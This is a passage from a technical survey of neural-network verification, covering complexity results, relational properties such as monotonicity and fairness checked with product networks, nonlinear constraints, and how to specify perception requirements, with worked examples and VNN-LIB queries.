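ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

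and required its output to lie between 0 and a small number ε. They meant this to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1. In fact, as Sälzer and Lange point out, every x from 0 to 1 passes. The consequences are drastic. If every input is 1/2, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, and the construction declares every formula satisfiable, even a contradictory one.

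The repaired component is ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this part, slightly differently, in a longer version of their paper. According to Sälzer and Lange, that version still lacked the limit on the length of the input.

Sälzer and Lange then asked how simple the network can be before the problem becomes easy. One hidden layer and one output are already enough for hardness. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

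y = sum over variables of [ReLU(1/2 − xi) + ReLU(xi − 1/2)] − sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

Each input must be between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. For the formula above, n/2 is 2, and the network has 11 ReLU units.

| Input | Sum over variables | Sum over clauses | y |
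|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row makes the formula true. The second makes the last clause false, and the third fails because its inputs are not 0 or 1. Since y never exceeds n/2, we can replace the condition y = n/2 with y ≥ n/2. The query then consists of a box on the inputs and one bound on one output, like property 1 of ACAS Xu. So simplifying the conditions further would not make the general problem easy.

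Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard even if all weights and biases come from three values, −c, 0 and d, for any positive c and d. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer, provided they may be deep.

Shallow networks with few inputs are easier to check. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each unit switches along a line, and 1,000 lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions. Solving a linear program for each region is a lot of work, but far less than solving 2^1000 of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, so it does not contradict the solvers' success on ACAS Xu.

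The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, which can switch between outputting zero and passing their input through. If every unit instead uses the identity function, the network is a single affine map Wx + v, however many layers it has. Reachability then takes one linear program, and verification takes one per output inequality. Bollig and Wurm both note that these problems are in P for such networks, meaning they can be solved in polynomial time.

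### Polynomials

The question remains decidable even with nonlinear polynomial conditions such as x1² + x2² ≤ 1. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all formulas about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and comparison, including formulas with alternating quantifiers. Bollig notes that later algorithms do this in doubly exponential time. A ReLU network translates into linear arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem still applies when we add polynomial conditions.

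With polynomial constraints, we may lose the short certificate. For example, the only solutions of x² = 2 are irrational, so we can't write out all their digits. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that translate into it. This class contains NP, and researchers generally suspect that it is larger.

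Checking a property can be ∃ℝ-hard even when its conditions are linear, if the network is not piecewise linear. For example, a network with units that compute squares can also multiply, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and so it can compute any polynomial. Checking whether its output y can satisfy the linear condition y = 0 then means checking whether the polynomial has a real root. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems related to ∃ℝ, lists reachability between two polytopes as ∃ℝ-hard for many common nonlinear activation functions.

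### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid function e^z/(1 + e^z) and tanh involve exponentials, which Tarski's theorem does not cover. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is also decidable, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verifying networks with smooth and piecewise smooth activations is equivalent to this problem.

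Bollig presents a proof of the equivalence for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(1 + max(0, z)). Going from networks to arithmetic is simple: y = sigmoid(z) is the same as y(1 + e^z) = e^z. The other direction has to recover logarithms from the activation functions. For r ≥ 1, NLReLU(r − 1) is ln r. For r between 0 and 1,

ln r = sigmoid⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r).

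At r = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to ln 0.5 = −0.693. The logic can express inverse functions because "sigmoid⁻¹(r) = z" means "sigmoid(z) = r". Inverting the logarithm in the same way gives the exponential, and the two together give products of positive numbers, since rs = e^(ln r + ln s).

Wurm points out that a computer cannot calculate certain sigmoidal functions exactly, so even for a single run of a network that uses them, it may be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger.

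In practice, an engineer can often accept a small tolerance. Bournez and colleagues consider a version of reachability with a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even for networks with at most six units per layer. The big theoretical advantage of ReLU networks therefore applies to exact answers.

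### Networks in a loop

The closure property holds for any fixed number of network runs, but it can fail when the number is unlimited. For example, starting at 1 and halving repeatedly reaches the points 1, 1/2, 1/4, and so on. Each step is a linear map, but the reachable set consists of infinitely many isolated points, so it is not a finite union of polytopes.

Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks with layers of at most four units that repeatedly receive their own output as input. They ask whether such a loop can get from one box to another. The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

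| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary (1,000 as a thousand strokes) | NP-complete |
| Written in binary (1,000 as 1111101000) | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

NEXP is the analogue of NP with exponentially long certificates, and its hardest problems are provably not in NP. Writing the step limit in binary raises the complexity to NEXP because each extra digit doubles the number of steps the limit can allow.

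The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols. A single number stores part of the tape in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, so the tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, which leaves a gap that lets a continuous function separate them. Most numbers in a box do not encode any tape, so the network uses its fourth coordinate to flag invalid digits. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever stop, none can decide reachability for these loops either, even though every condition involved is linear.

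### Does Euclidean distance make the problem harder?

Wurm proves that robustness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The proof fails for Euclidean distance because the ball around the input is not semilinear. Wurm concludes that moving to such distances crosses the "presumably large gap" between NP and ∃ℝ.

For Euclidean distance and a classifier's label, this conclusion is too pessimistic. Suppose the label must stay the same for all inputs within distance δ of p. Fix an activation pattern and one rival label. The inputs with this pattern for which the rival scores at least as high as the correct label form a polytope, exactly as before. The ball contains one of them if and only if the point of the polytope nearest to p is at most δ away. So we minimise

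(x1 − p1)² + … + (xn − pn)²

subject to linear inequalities and compare the result with δ². This is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that such programs can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

A pattern and a rival label therefore again certify that a robustness claim is false, so Euclidean robustness is in co-NP. Wurm also shows that it is at least as hard as robustness in the maximum norm. Together, these results make it co-NP-complete, like the version with a box.

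Irrational numbers cause no trouble here, as a small example shows. Take a classifier whose two scores are x1 and x2, and let p = (1, 2), where the second label wins. The nearest point where the scores tie is (1.5, 1.5). Its distance from p is irrational (about 0.707), but its coordinates are rational, and so is the squared distance, 0.5. In general, the point of a polytope nearest to p solves a system of linear equations, so its coordinates are rational whenever p and the numbers in the inequalities are.

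The argument covers only one Euclidean ball around the input, with linear conditions for everything else. If a property requires the output vector to stay within a Euclidean distance of its original value, a counterexample is an output outside a ball. That region is not convex, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not directly cover several balls at once. Distances based on higher powers behave differently. With fourth powers, the point on the line x1 + 2x2 = 1 nearest to the origin has x2 = ∛2·x1, so its coordinates are irrational. Wurm's claim also covers these distances and may be right for some of them, but the paper does not prove ∃ℝ-hardness for any.

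Linear constraints are sufficient for decidability and short certificates, but not necessary for either. The question stays decidable with polynomial constraints, and with a Euclidean ball around the input, the certificates also stay short. The stronger reason to use linear constraints is practical, since most solvers work with linear programs or linear bounds, and VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express squared terms. Someone who needs a Euclidean ball can look for a solver that supports it or approximate the ball with linear inequalities.

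## Rewriting properties that are not linear or that compare several runs

Most of the properties so far describe a single run of one network and use only linear inequalities. Many requirements don't have this form. "A higher income never lowers the credit score" compares two runs, and "the predicted power flows obey the laws of physics" involves sines and cosines. Rewriting such a requirement often lets an ordinary solver check it, but the new version may take longer to check or mean something slightly different.

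### Properties that compare two runs

A relational property compares two or more runs of a network, or runs of two networks. The table lists common ones, where x and x′ are the two inputs.

| Property | Relation between the inputs | Required relation between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate | N(x′) ≥ N(x) |
| Global robustness | No coordinate differs by more than ε | The outputs differ by at most δ |
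| Fairness | Only a protected attribute, such as gender, differs | Same decision |
| Equivalence of N and M | Both networks receive the same input | N(x) and M(x) differ by at most ε, or give the same label |

A counterexample is a pair of inputs, and neither output has to be wrong on its own.

Most solvers expect one network and one run. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, get around this with a method from program verification: they put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one. The result is called a product network. For the maximum network, it has the inputs x1, x2, x1′, x2′, the outputs y, y′, and these weight matrices:

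```
 1 -1  0  0
 0  1  0  0
 0 -1  0  0          1  1 -1  0  0  0
 0  0  1 -1          0  0  0  1  1 -1
 0  0  0  1
 0  0  0 -1
```

The zeros keep the copies separate. Monotonicity is now an ordinary linear property: if x1 ≤ x1′ and x2 ≤ x2′, then y ≤ y′. The VNN-LIB 1.0 query needs three assertions after the declarations:

```
(assert (<= X_0 X_2))
(assert (<= X_1 X_3))
(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))
```

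If we also restrict both inputs to the square 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, only the first unit of each copy can switch, which leaves four cases.

| First unit, copy 1 | First unit, copy 2 | y | y′ | Why y ≤ y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 | x1′ | x1 ≤ x1′ |
| on | off | x1 | x2′ | x1 ≤ x1′ ≤ x2′ |
| off | on | x2 | x1′ | x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x1′ |
| off | off | x2 | x2′ | x2 ≤ x2′ |

The second network from the background section, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, is not monotone. When x2 is clearly larger than x1, raising x1 by 1 changes the output by 0.24 × 0.33 − 0.84 × 0.1 = −0.0048. For example, the output falls from 3.0616 at (0, 3) to 3.0568 at (1, 3), a counterexample that few people would find by testing.

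The inequality x1 ≤ x1′ involves two inputs, so the precondition isn't a box. For a solver that accepts only boxes, we can replace the inputs x1′ and x2′ with the differences d1 = x1′ − x1 and d2 = x2′ − x2. The first unit of the second copy then computes x1 − x2 + d1 − d2, and the precondition becomes d1 ≥ 0 and d2 ≥ 0. For global robustness, each difference lies between −ε and ε.

A property that compares two runs needs only one copy of the network if the input to one run is fixed. Kaulen and colleagues describe networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, with monotonicity properties around given points. The network's output at a given point is a known number, so an ordinary query can compare the other run with it.

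To check fairness, the two copies of the network can share every input except the protected attribute. If the data represent that attribute as 0 or 1, the first copy receives 0 and the second receives 1. Checking that both copies make the same decision takes one query per class, to search for a case where the first copy chooses that class and the second doesn't.

### Global robustness of a classifier

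Local robustness concerns the inputs near a given input. A global version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label, but no classifier that uses at least two labels can satisfy this for all inputs. If two inputs have different labels, the straight line between them can be divided into steps shorter than ε. The label changes across at least one of these steps, and the endpoints of that step are a counterexample.

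Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore consider only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. They define confidence as the highest class score minus the second highest, and require that an input with confidence of at least δ keeps its label under a given change. With k classes, the condition that class c leads by at least δ is k − 1 linear inequalities on the outputs of the first copy of the network. The condition that selects which inputs to check now constrains outputs, which a query allows.

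The tool VHAGaR searches for the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds. In one example, the change blackens a 3 × 3 square in the middle of a digit image, and VHAGaR finds how large a lead ensures that a 2 is not reclassified as a 3. The guarantee also covers images of pure noise.

### What the second copy costs

A product network has twice as many units, but the bigger problem is that a solver can lose information about how the copies are related. Suppose both inputs lie in the square and differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The larger of two numbers changes by at most 0.1 if each number does, so |y − y′| ≤ 0.1. A solver that bounds each copy separately gets at best 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y′ ≤ 3, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 2.

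Bounding the differences directly is much better. Δ denotes the value in the first copy minus the value in the second. The first unit receives z = x1 − x2, and Δz lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The unit's output r moves in the same direction as z and by no more than z does, so Δr lies between 0 and Δz. Since y = r + x2, adding the bounds gives |Δy| ≤ 0.3.

As with the single ReLU, straight lines give a tighter bound. The line through (−0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) gives Δr ≤ (Δz + 0.2)/2, and therefore

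Δy ≤ (Δx1 + Δx2 + 0.2)/2 ≤ 0.2.

The rest of the proof depends on the sign of Δz. If Δz ≥ 0, then Δr ≤ Δz and Δy ≤ Δx1 ≤ 0.1. If Δz ≤ 0, then Δr ≤ 0 and Δy ≤ Δx2 ≤ 0.1. The lower bound, Δy ≥ −0.1, follows in the same way.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SABRE, a tool that uses this kind of split, and describe it in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. SABRE first runs an earlier tool, RaVeN, which bounds differences without splitting, and then splits whatever RaVeN could not prove. They compared SABRE with two methods that split on whether a single unit is on or off, as solvers do for ordinary properties.

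| Networks | Instances | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting differences | Added by splitting single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 or 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 or 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 or 8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 or 31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 or 24 |

SABRE solves 109 of the 230 ACAS Xu instances (47%) with a time limit of 420 seconds each. In the competition, several tools solve all the ACAS Xu instances that involve only one run, within a much shorter time limit. The comparison is rough because the properties differ, but adding a second run makes even these small networks hard to verify. For the image networks, the "global" properties are not really global, because both inputs must lie in a small box around a given image.

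On the photographs, splitting single units worked better overall. Its advantage came from the smallest distance between the inputs, 1/256, where it added 16 instances and SABRE added 5. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and splitting single units added 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weak result to the many units in this network that can switch. SABRE is also incomplete, because the sign of Δz does not determine whether the units are on or off. Δr can therefore still be anything between 0 and Δz, and further splits may never settle the question.

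VHAGaR's specialised encoding gave much tighter bounds on δ than the general solver Marabou. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. For the blackened square, VHAGaR found the exact value, while Marabou's gap was 86.6.

Athavale and colleagues checked fairness with Marabou on networks of up to 50 units. For a network that rates credit applicants, Marabou proved in 10 seconds that gender does not change the rating. For a network trained on COMPAS data to predict reoffending, it found that ethnicity could change the prediction even when the network was more than 99% confident. It found no such case above 99.9% confidence, but that check took 171 minutes. A useless network that gives everyone the same label would also pass these checks.

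### Why a merged file is slower

VNN-LIB 1.0 allows only one network per query, so users have to merge the copies into a single file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. A merged file for two copies of an ACAS Xu network does not mark unit 301 as a copy of unit 1. The solver calculates bounds for both units, but nothing in the file would lead it to examine their difference, which the proof above relied on. The merged file also differs from the deployed one, so a mistake in the merging could invalidate the result.

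VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare that two networks are equal. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a compiler for the Vehicle language that removes unnecessary copies of a network by detecting when two uses must receive the same input. In the paper's main example, the compiler reduces four copies to two.

### Equivalence of two networks

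Equivalence checks are useful after someone prunes a network (removes connections to make it smaller) or retrains it. Wurm merges the two networks' inputs and subtracts their outputs. This produces a single network with the same number of inputs as each original, and turns the equivalence question into a bound on its output.

On the square, the second network's output exceeds the maximum network's by at least 0.052 and at most 0.0672, so the two agree to within 0.07. Since the maximum network satisfies y ≤ 3, the second network satisfies y ≤ 3.07. We can carry a property over to a new network in this way, with some slack.

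In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues bound the differences between two networks layer by layer. On networks that sort particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, their tool VeryDiff was more than 300 times faster at the median than α,β-CROWN, which had to treat the pair as one large network. The method works best when the two networks have similar weights, as they usually do after pruning.

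The gain disappears if the two networks only have to give the same label. Small differences between their scores can change the label where the highest score is barely above the second highest, as it is near a boundary between two labels. If no score differs by more than ε, a lead of more than 2ε guarantees the same label. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, in which the second network has to give the same label only where the first is confident. For this property, VeryDiff proved 327% more instances than α,β-CROWN.

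All of these rewritings preserve the meaning of a relational property that compares a fixed number of runs and uses linear conditions. The product network satisfies the new property exactly when the original network satisfies the old one. However, the rewritings can make verification much slower and less convenient.

### Replacing a curved set with a polytope

Discs and balls are not semilinear, so we have to approximate them. The approximation is safe if it enlarges the precondition and shrinks the postcondition. The new property then covers every input that the old one did, and every output it accepts was acceptable before, so a proof of the new property also proves the old one. A counterexample to the new property may be spurious, because its input may lie outside the original precondition or its output may satisfy the original postcondition. We can check this by substituting the input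 and output values into the original formulas.

In the query, both regions grow, because shrinking the postcondition makes its negation larger.

Suppose we want to prove that the maximum network outputs at least 1.25 for every input in the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The smallest box around the disc is 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 3, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. A solver that receives this box may report (1, 1), where the output is 1. But (1, 1) is about 1.41 from the centre, so it isn't in the disc and the counterexample is spurious. Four more inequalities cut off the corners and leave an octagon:

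−1.4143 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1.4143 and 2.5857 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 5.4143.

The exact numbers would involve √2, and rounding them outwards keeps the approximation safe. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so y ≥ 2.5857/2 ≈ 1.293, and the property is true.

The corners of this octagon are 1.082 from the centre. The corners of a 16-sided polygon would be 1.020 away. If the disc were a postcondition, we would put the octagon inside it with its corners on the circle, so the middle of each side would be 0.924 from the centre.

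In high dimensions, a box approximates a Euclidean ball very poorly. For digit images with 784 pixels, the smallest box around a ball has corners √784 = 28 radii from the centre. Most of the box lies far outside the ball, and a solver may find counterexamples there. The box has 2^784 corners, too many to cut off one at a time.

Extra variables help, as they did for the sum-norm ball. We can group the differences from the original image in pairs and give each pair (a, b) a variable t for its length √(a² + b²). The inequalities of a 32-sided polygon relate t to a and b. We then pair these lengths in the same way until only one remains, and require it to be at most the radius. This takes 10 rounds and about 25,000 inequalities, and the resulting region extends at most 5% beyond the ball. But the query then has hundreds of additional inputs, and many solvers would handle it badly.

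Replacing a curved set with a linear approximation loses some expressiveness. But if a property holds with some margin, a fine enough approximation is in principle sufficient to prove it, though the number of inequalities limits how fine the approximation can be in practice.

### Softmax confidence

The same rule applies to confidence. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns the scores z1, …, zk into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence in class i is e^(zi) divided by the sum of all the e^(zj).

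With two classes, a condition on the confidence is linear. The first class has a confidence above 0.9 exactly when z1 − z2 > ln 9, or about 2.197. With ten classes, a confidence above 0.9 still implies that the winning class leads each other score by more than 2.197. These nine inequalities are therefore a safe, enlarged precondition, but they also admit cases where all nine leads are barely above 2.197 and the confidence is only about 0.5.

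Athavale and colleagues use a similar bound and then approximate the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight pieces. They prove that, for ten classes, the approximation can understate the confidence by up to 0.5 plus twice the error of the straight pieces. For two classes, the limit is just twice that error. They allowed an error of 0.005 in the curve, which is more than the gap between 0.999 and 1. The COMPAS result for confidence above 99.9% therefore needs some caution, unless the query allowed for this error. With two classes, a plain condition on the difference between the scores would have avoided the problem.

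### Computing the nonlinear quantity in extra layers

The postcondition can also stay linear if the network calculates the nonlinear quantity, as in the competition's power-flow benchmark, ml4acopf. Its networks predict settings for an electricity grid, such as how much each generator should produce. The settings must obey physical constraints, such as the requirement that the power flowing into each junction match the power flowing out. These constraints contain squares, sines and cosines.

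Kaulen and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers put the constraints into the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The first part of the network, which uses only ReLUs, predicts the settings, and the second part calculates how much they violate each constraint. The property is then an upper bound on these violations. It is equivalent to the original requirement, but the network is no longer a ReLU network, so the solver has to support the new functions.

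Extra layers can also go in front of a network. Making an image brighter, for example, adds the same amount to all 784 pixels. If a new first layer adds this amount to a fixed image, the amount is the network's only input, and the precondition is an interval. ReLUs can exactly clip any pixel values that go above 1 or below 0.

If a solver supports only ReLUs, the extra layers can approximate a curve with straight line segments. Suppose a network predicts how a pendulum with friction moves, and we want to prove that each step reduces the pendulum's energy. In suitable units, the energy for small swings is p² + v², where p is the position and v the velocity. If we divide the range from −1 to 1 into eight equal intervals and join the points on the curve p² at their ends, the segments overestimate p² by at most 1/64. We can use this overestimate for the energy after the step, but we need an underestimate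 for the energy before it, which we can get from tangents. If we prove that the approximate energy decreases, the real energy must decrease too. The method fails near the rest position, where the real decrease is smaller than the approximation errors.

Control engineers prove that a controlled system returns to rest by showing that an energy-like function V, called a Lyapunov function, decreases at every step. Checking this requires the controller, a model of how the system moves, and the values of V before and after the step, so the property is both relational and nonlinear.

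The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the equations of motion are nonlinear, so the proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to imitate them. This leaves ReLU as the only nonlinear function, but the proof then applies to the network that imitates the equations. To extend the proof to the equations themselves, we would also need a proven bound on the network's error, and to extend it to a real drone, we would need to trust the equations. The precondition selects states in a ring c1 < V(x) < c2, which leaves out the area around the rest position.

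Extra layers can exactly express anything that the solver's functions can compute. A straight-line approximation is slightly less accurate, and it is safe only if every error goes in the right direction. Replacing the equations with a trained network does not guarantee this.

### Solvers that accept nonlinear constraints

A solver can also work with a curved set or function directly. For a Euclidean ball around the input, this requires only a small change to the linear-bounds method. On the square, the maximum network satisfies

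y ≤ (x1 + 3x2 + 3)/4.

At the centre (1, 2), the right-hand side is 2.5. In the box, which extends 1 in each direction, it can rise by (1 + 3)/4 = 1, giving the earlier bound of 3.5. In the disc of radius 1, it can rise by only √(1² + 3²)/4, or about 0.79, so y ≤ 3.29. This calculation needs no polygons or extra variables. For 784 pixels with equal coefficients, the maximum rise is 28 times smaller in the ball than in the box.

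A more general approach uses quadratic inequalities throughout. To prove x1 ≤ 1 on the unit disc, for example, one can write

x1 − 1 + ½(1 − x1² − x2²) = −½(x1 − 1)² − ½x2².

The right-hand side is never positive, and the term in brackets on the left is never negative inside the disc, so x1 − 1 cannot be positive there. The difficult step is finding the multiplier ½, much like finding λ in Dvijotham and colleagues' method. *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this when the input and output sets are ellipsoids. The method replaces each ReLU with a quadratic inequality such as r(z − r) ≥ 0, which is true for r = ReLU(z) but also for every other r between 0 and z. A semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program and usually takes longer to solve, then searches for all the multipliers at once. The property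 holds if the search finds them, but may still hold if it doesn't.

For sines and other smooth functions, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT extend the idea behind the triangle relaxation by bounding the curve on each interval with simpler shapes, such as a pair of straight lines. They combine this with branch and bound. Halving an interval reduces the gap between the lines to about a quarter of its size. One split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, but a sine is not exactly linear on any interval, however small. A property that holds with no margin can therefore remain undecided no matter how many splits are made. PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

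Support for such functions is still limited. In 2025, four of the seven ranked tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and SobolBox) entered the power-flow benchmark, and SobolBox's "holds" verdicts are not proofs. Only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered LSNC-ReLU, although ReLU is its only nonlinear function.

Nonlinear constraints in the query itself are even rarer. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 allows products of variables, so a query can define a ball by squared distance, but Daggitt and colleagues note that few solvers accept nonlinear constraints. Using one of these solvers sacrifices no expressiveness, but the user may lose the guarantee of a verdict and most of the choice between tools.

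## Requirements about meaning, probability or behaviour over time

A network that drives a car from camera images should brake if a pedestrian is in the picture. The postcondition, that braking gets the highest score, is easy to write. But nobody can write the precondition as a list of inequalities on pixels, because pedestrians can be near or far, half hidden by a van, or carrying an umbrella. The methods of the previous section can't be applied to this requirement because they all start from a formula.

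### Meaning in terms of pixels

Seshia, Desai and colleagues wrote in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that it is "very hard, if not impossible" to formally specify a task that mimics human perception. Albarghouthi argues that specifying is harder than verifying.

Local robustness is not a substitute for a requirement about meaning. A proof for a box of radius 0.05 around one photograph doesn't cover pictures outside the box, and a very small movement in the scene can produce such a picture. If a pedestrian in dark clothes in front of a white wall shifts by one pixel, some pixels along the outline change by nearly 1, about twenty times the permitted amount. Seshia and colleagues also object that some misclassifications matter much more than others. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may still brake.

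One reply is to settle for necessary conditions for correctness, as *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a survey of research directions, recommends. Some of these need no definition of any object. In Albarghouthi's example, a network that describes how objects are stacked should never report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. If the network has one score per relation and reports those with positive scores, the query is:

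```
(assert (> Y_0 0.0))   ; A is on B
(assert (> Y_1 0.0))   ; B is on C
(assert (> Y_2 0.0))   ; C is on A
```

The precondition can allow every image. A network with this property may still get every stack wrong, but it cannot produce this contradiction.

Engineers can also state the requirement at a point in the system where the numbers already have a meaning. Many cars have one network that finds objects and a separate planner that receives their distances and speeds. "If the nearest pedestrian is less than 20 metres away, brake" is a linear property of the planner, but verifying it doesn't verify the network that finds the objects.

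Seshia and colleagues specify the behaviour of the whole car, requiring its distance to every obstacle to exceed a minimum while it moves. This requirement is precise and doesn't mention pixels, but proving it requires a model of the road and the camera. They could not derive a specification for the network itself from such requirements, only hints about where to look for its mistakes.

### A second network as the definition

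Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the missing formula with another network. They train a detector for the concept, which they call a specification network, and use its answer as the precondition. For the pedestrian, let Y_0 and Y_1 be the detector's scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and Y_2 and Y_3 the controller's scores for "brake" and "continue". After the pixel bounds, a counterexample query needs only two lines:

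```
(assert (> Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (>= Y_3 Y_2))
```

Both networks receive the same picture, so we can merge them as in an equivalence check.

Even though the detector will sometimes be wrong, a proof that the property holds for all pictures limits how often the controller can fail. Whenever the car fails to brake for a real pedestrian, the detector has missed that pedestrian too. So if the detector misses 2 in 1,000 pedestrians, the controller fails to brake for at most 2 in 1,000 on the same pictures. This is useful if somebody has tested the detector much more thoroughly than the controller. Otherwise, one could test the controller on the same labelled pictures. A cautious detector that answers "pedestrian" when in doubt misses fewer people, but the controller then has to brake for all its false alarms.

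Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could provide reference detectors.

The experiments tested the idea on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, with images of at most 784 pixels and hidden layers of at most 35 units. Each of the 2,200 checks had a time limit of 30 minutes.

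| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector sees class c, the classifier answers c | Violated, one timeout | Holds in all cases |
| If the input resembles the training data and the classifier answers c, its confidence is high | Violated | Violated |
| Two networks' outputs differ by at most ε | Violated | Violated |

The proofs account for only 50 of the 2,200 checks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, which they say explains the many violations. They attribute the proofs for traffic signs to the low resolution of the images. Another possible explanation is that some detectors never answer "yes", which would make the property trivially true. The proofs cover every possible input, including noise, and it would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed on all of them. A query for any input that the detector accepts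 would settle this.

### Keeping to realistic pictures

The second property in the table uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct unfamiliar inputs badly, so the property applies only if every pixel of the reconstruction is within ε of the original. This is a linear condition on the autoencoder's inputs and outputs.

Adding the condition made the counterexamples much more useful. When Xie and colleagues dropped it, the solver's counterexamples for digits were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. With it, the examples they show look far more like digits. But the user has to trust that the autoencoder accepts all realistic inputs, because the property doesn't cover those it rejects. A smaller ε excludes more noise, but probably more real pictures too.

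One can also generate pictures instead of filtering them. Seshia and colleagues describe a scene by meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and assume a rendering procedure R that turns the features s into a picture. If R is itself a neural network, we can place it in front of the controller N and verify N(R(s)). The precondition is then a box on the features, such as a pedestrian being 5 to 30 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to either side. The brightness layer in the previous section is a very simple renderer with one feature. A counterexample comes with a description of the scene, such as "12 metres ahead, 1 metre to the left".

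Here the user has to trust the renderer. With three features, its pictures form only a three-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, so a real photograph will almost never match one exactly. We can let each pixel differ from the rendered picture by up to δ, but this adds 784 inputs and makes the query much harder. Somebody also has to measure whether real photographs stay within δ of rendered ones.

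One can also use an activation pattern as the precondition, assuming that inputs with the same pattern share a meaning.

### Sentences as points

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, study a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. Users can ask in many ways, such as "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". An embedding function turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector to decide whether the sentence asks this question. The linear constraints apply to the vector.

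A vector between two images is itself an image, but a vector between two embedded sentences may not correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions of vectors and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap. They report that usually "only a tiny fraction" of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. The fraction is actually zero, since a region contains infinitely many vectors but there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. The number of new rephrasings of a question that fall inside the region is more informative, and this is roughly what they measure and call generalisability. Small balls around known sentences are easier to verify but contain few new sentences, and if the balls are enlarged to include more, the solver can verify fewer of the balls.

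They get better results by embedding a sentence together with several rephrasings and drawing a box around all the points. Rotating the box can make it fit more tightly. Suppose three versions of a question have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2.2) and (3, 3). The smallest ordinary box is 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 3, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, with an area of 4. The rotated box

2 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 6, −0.2 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 0

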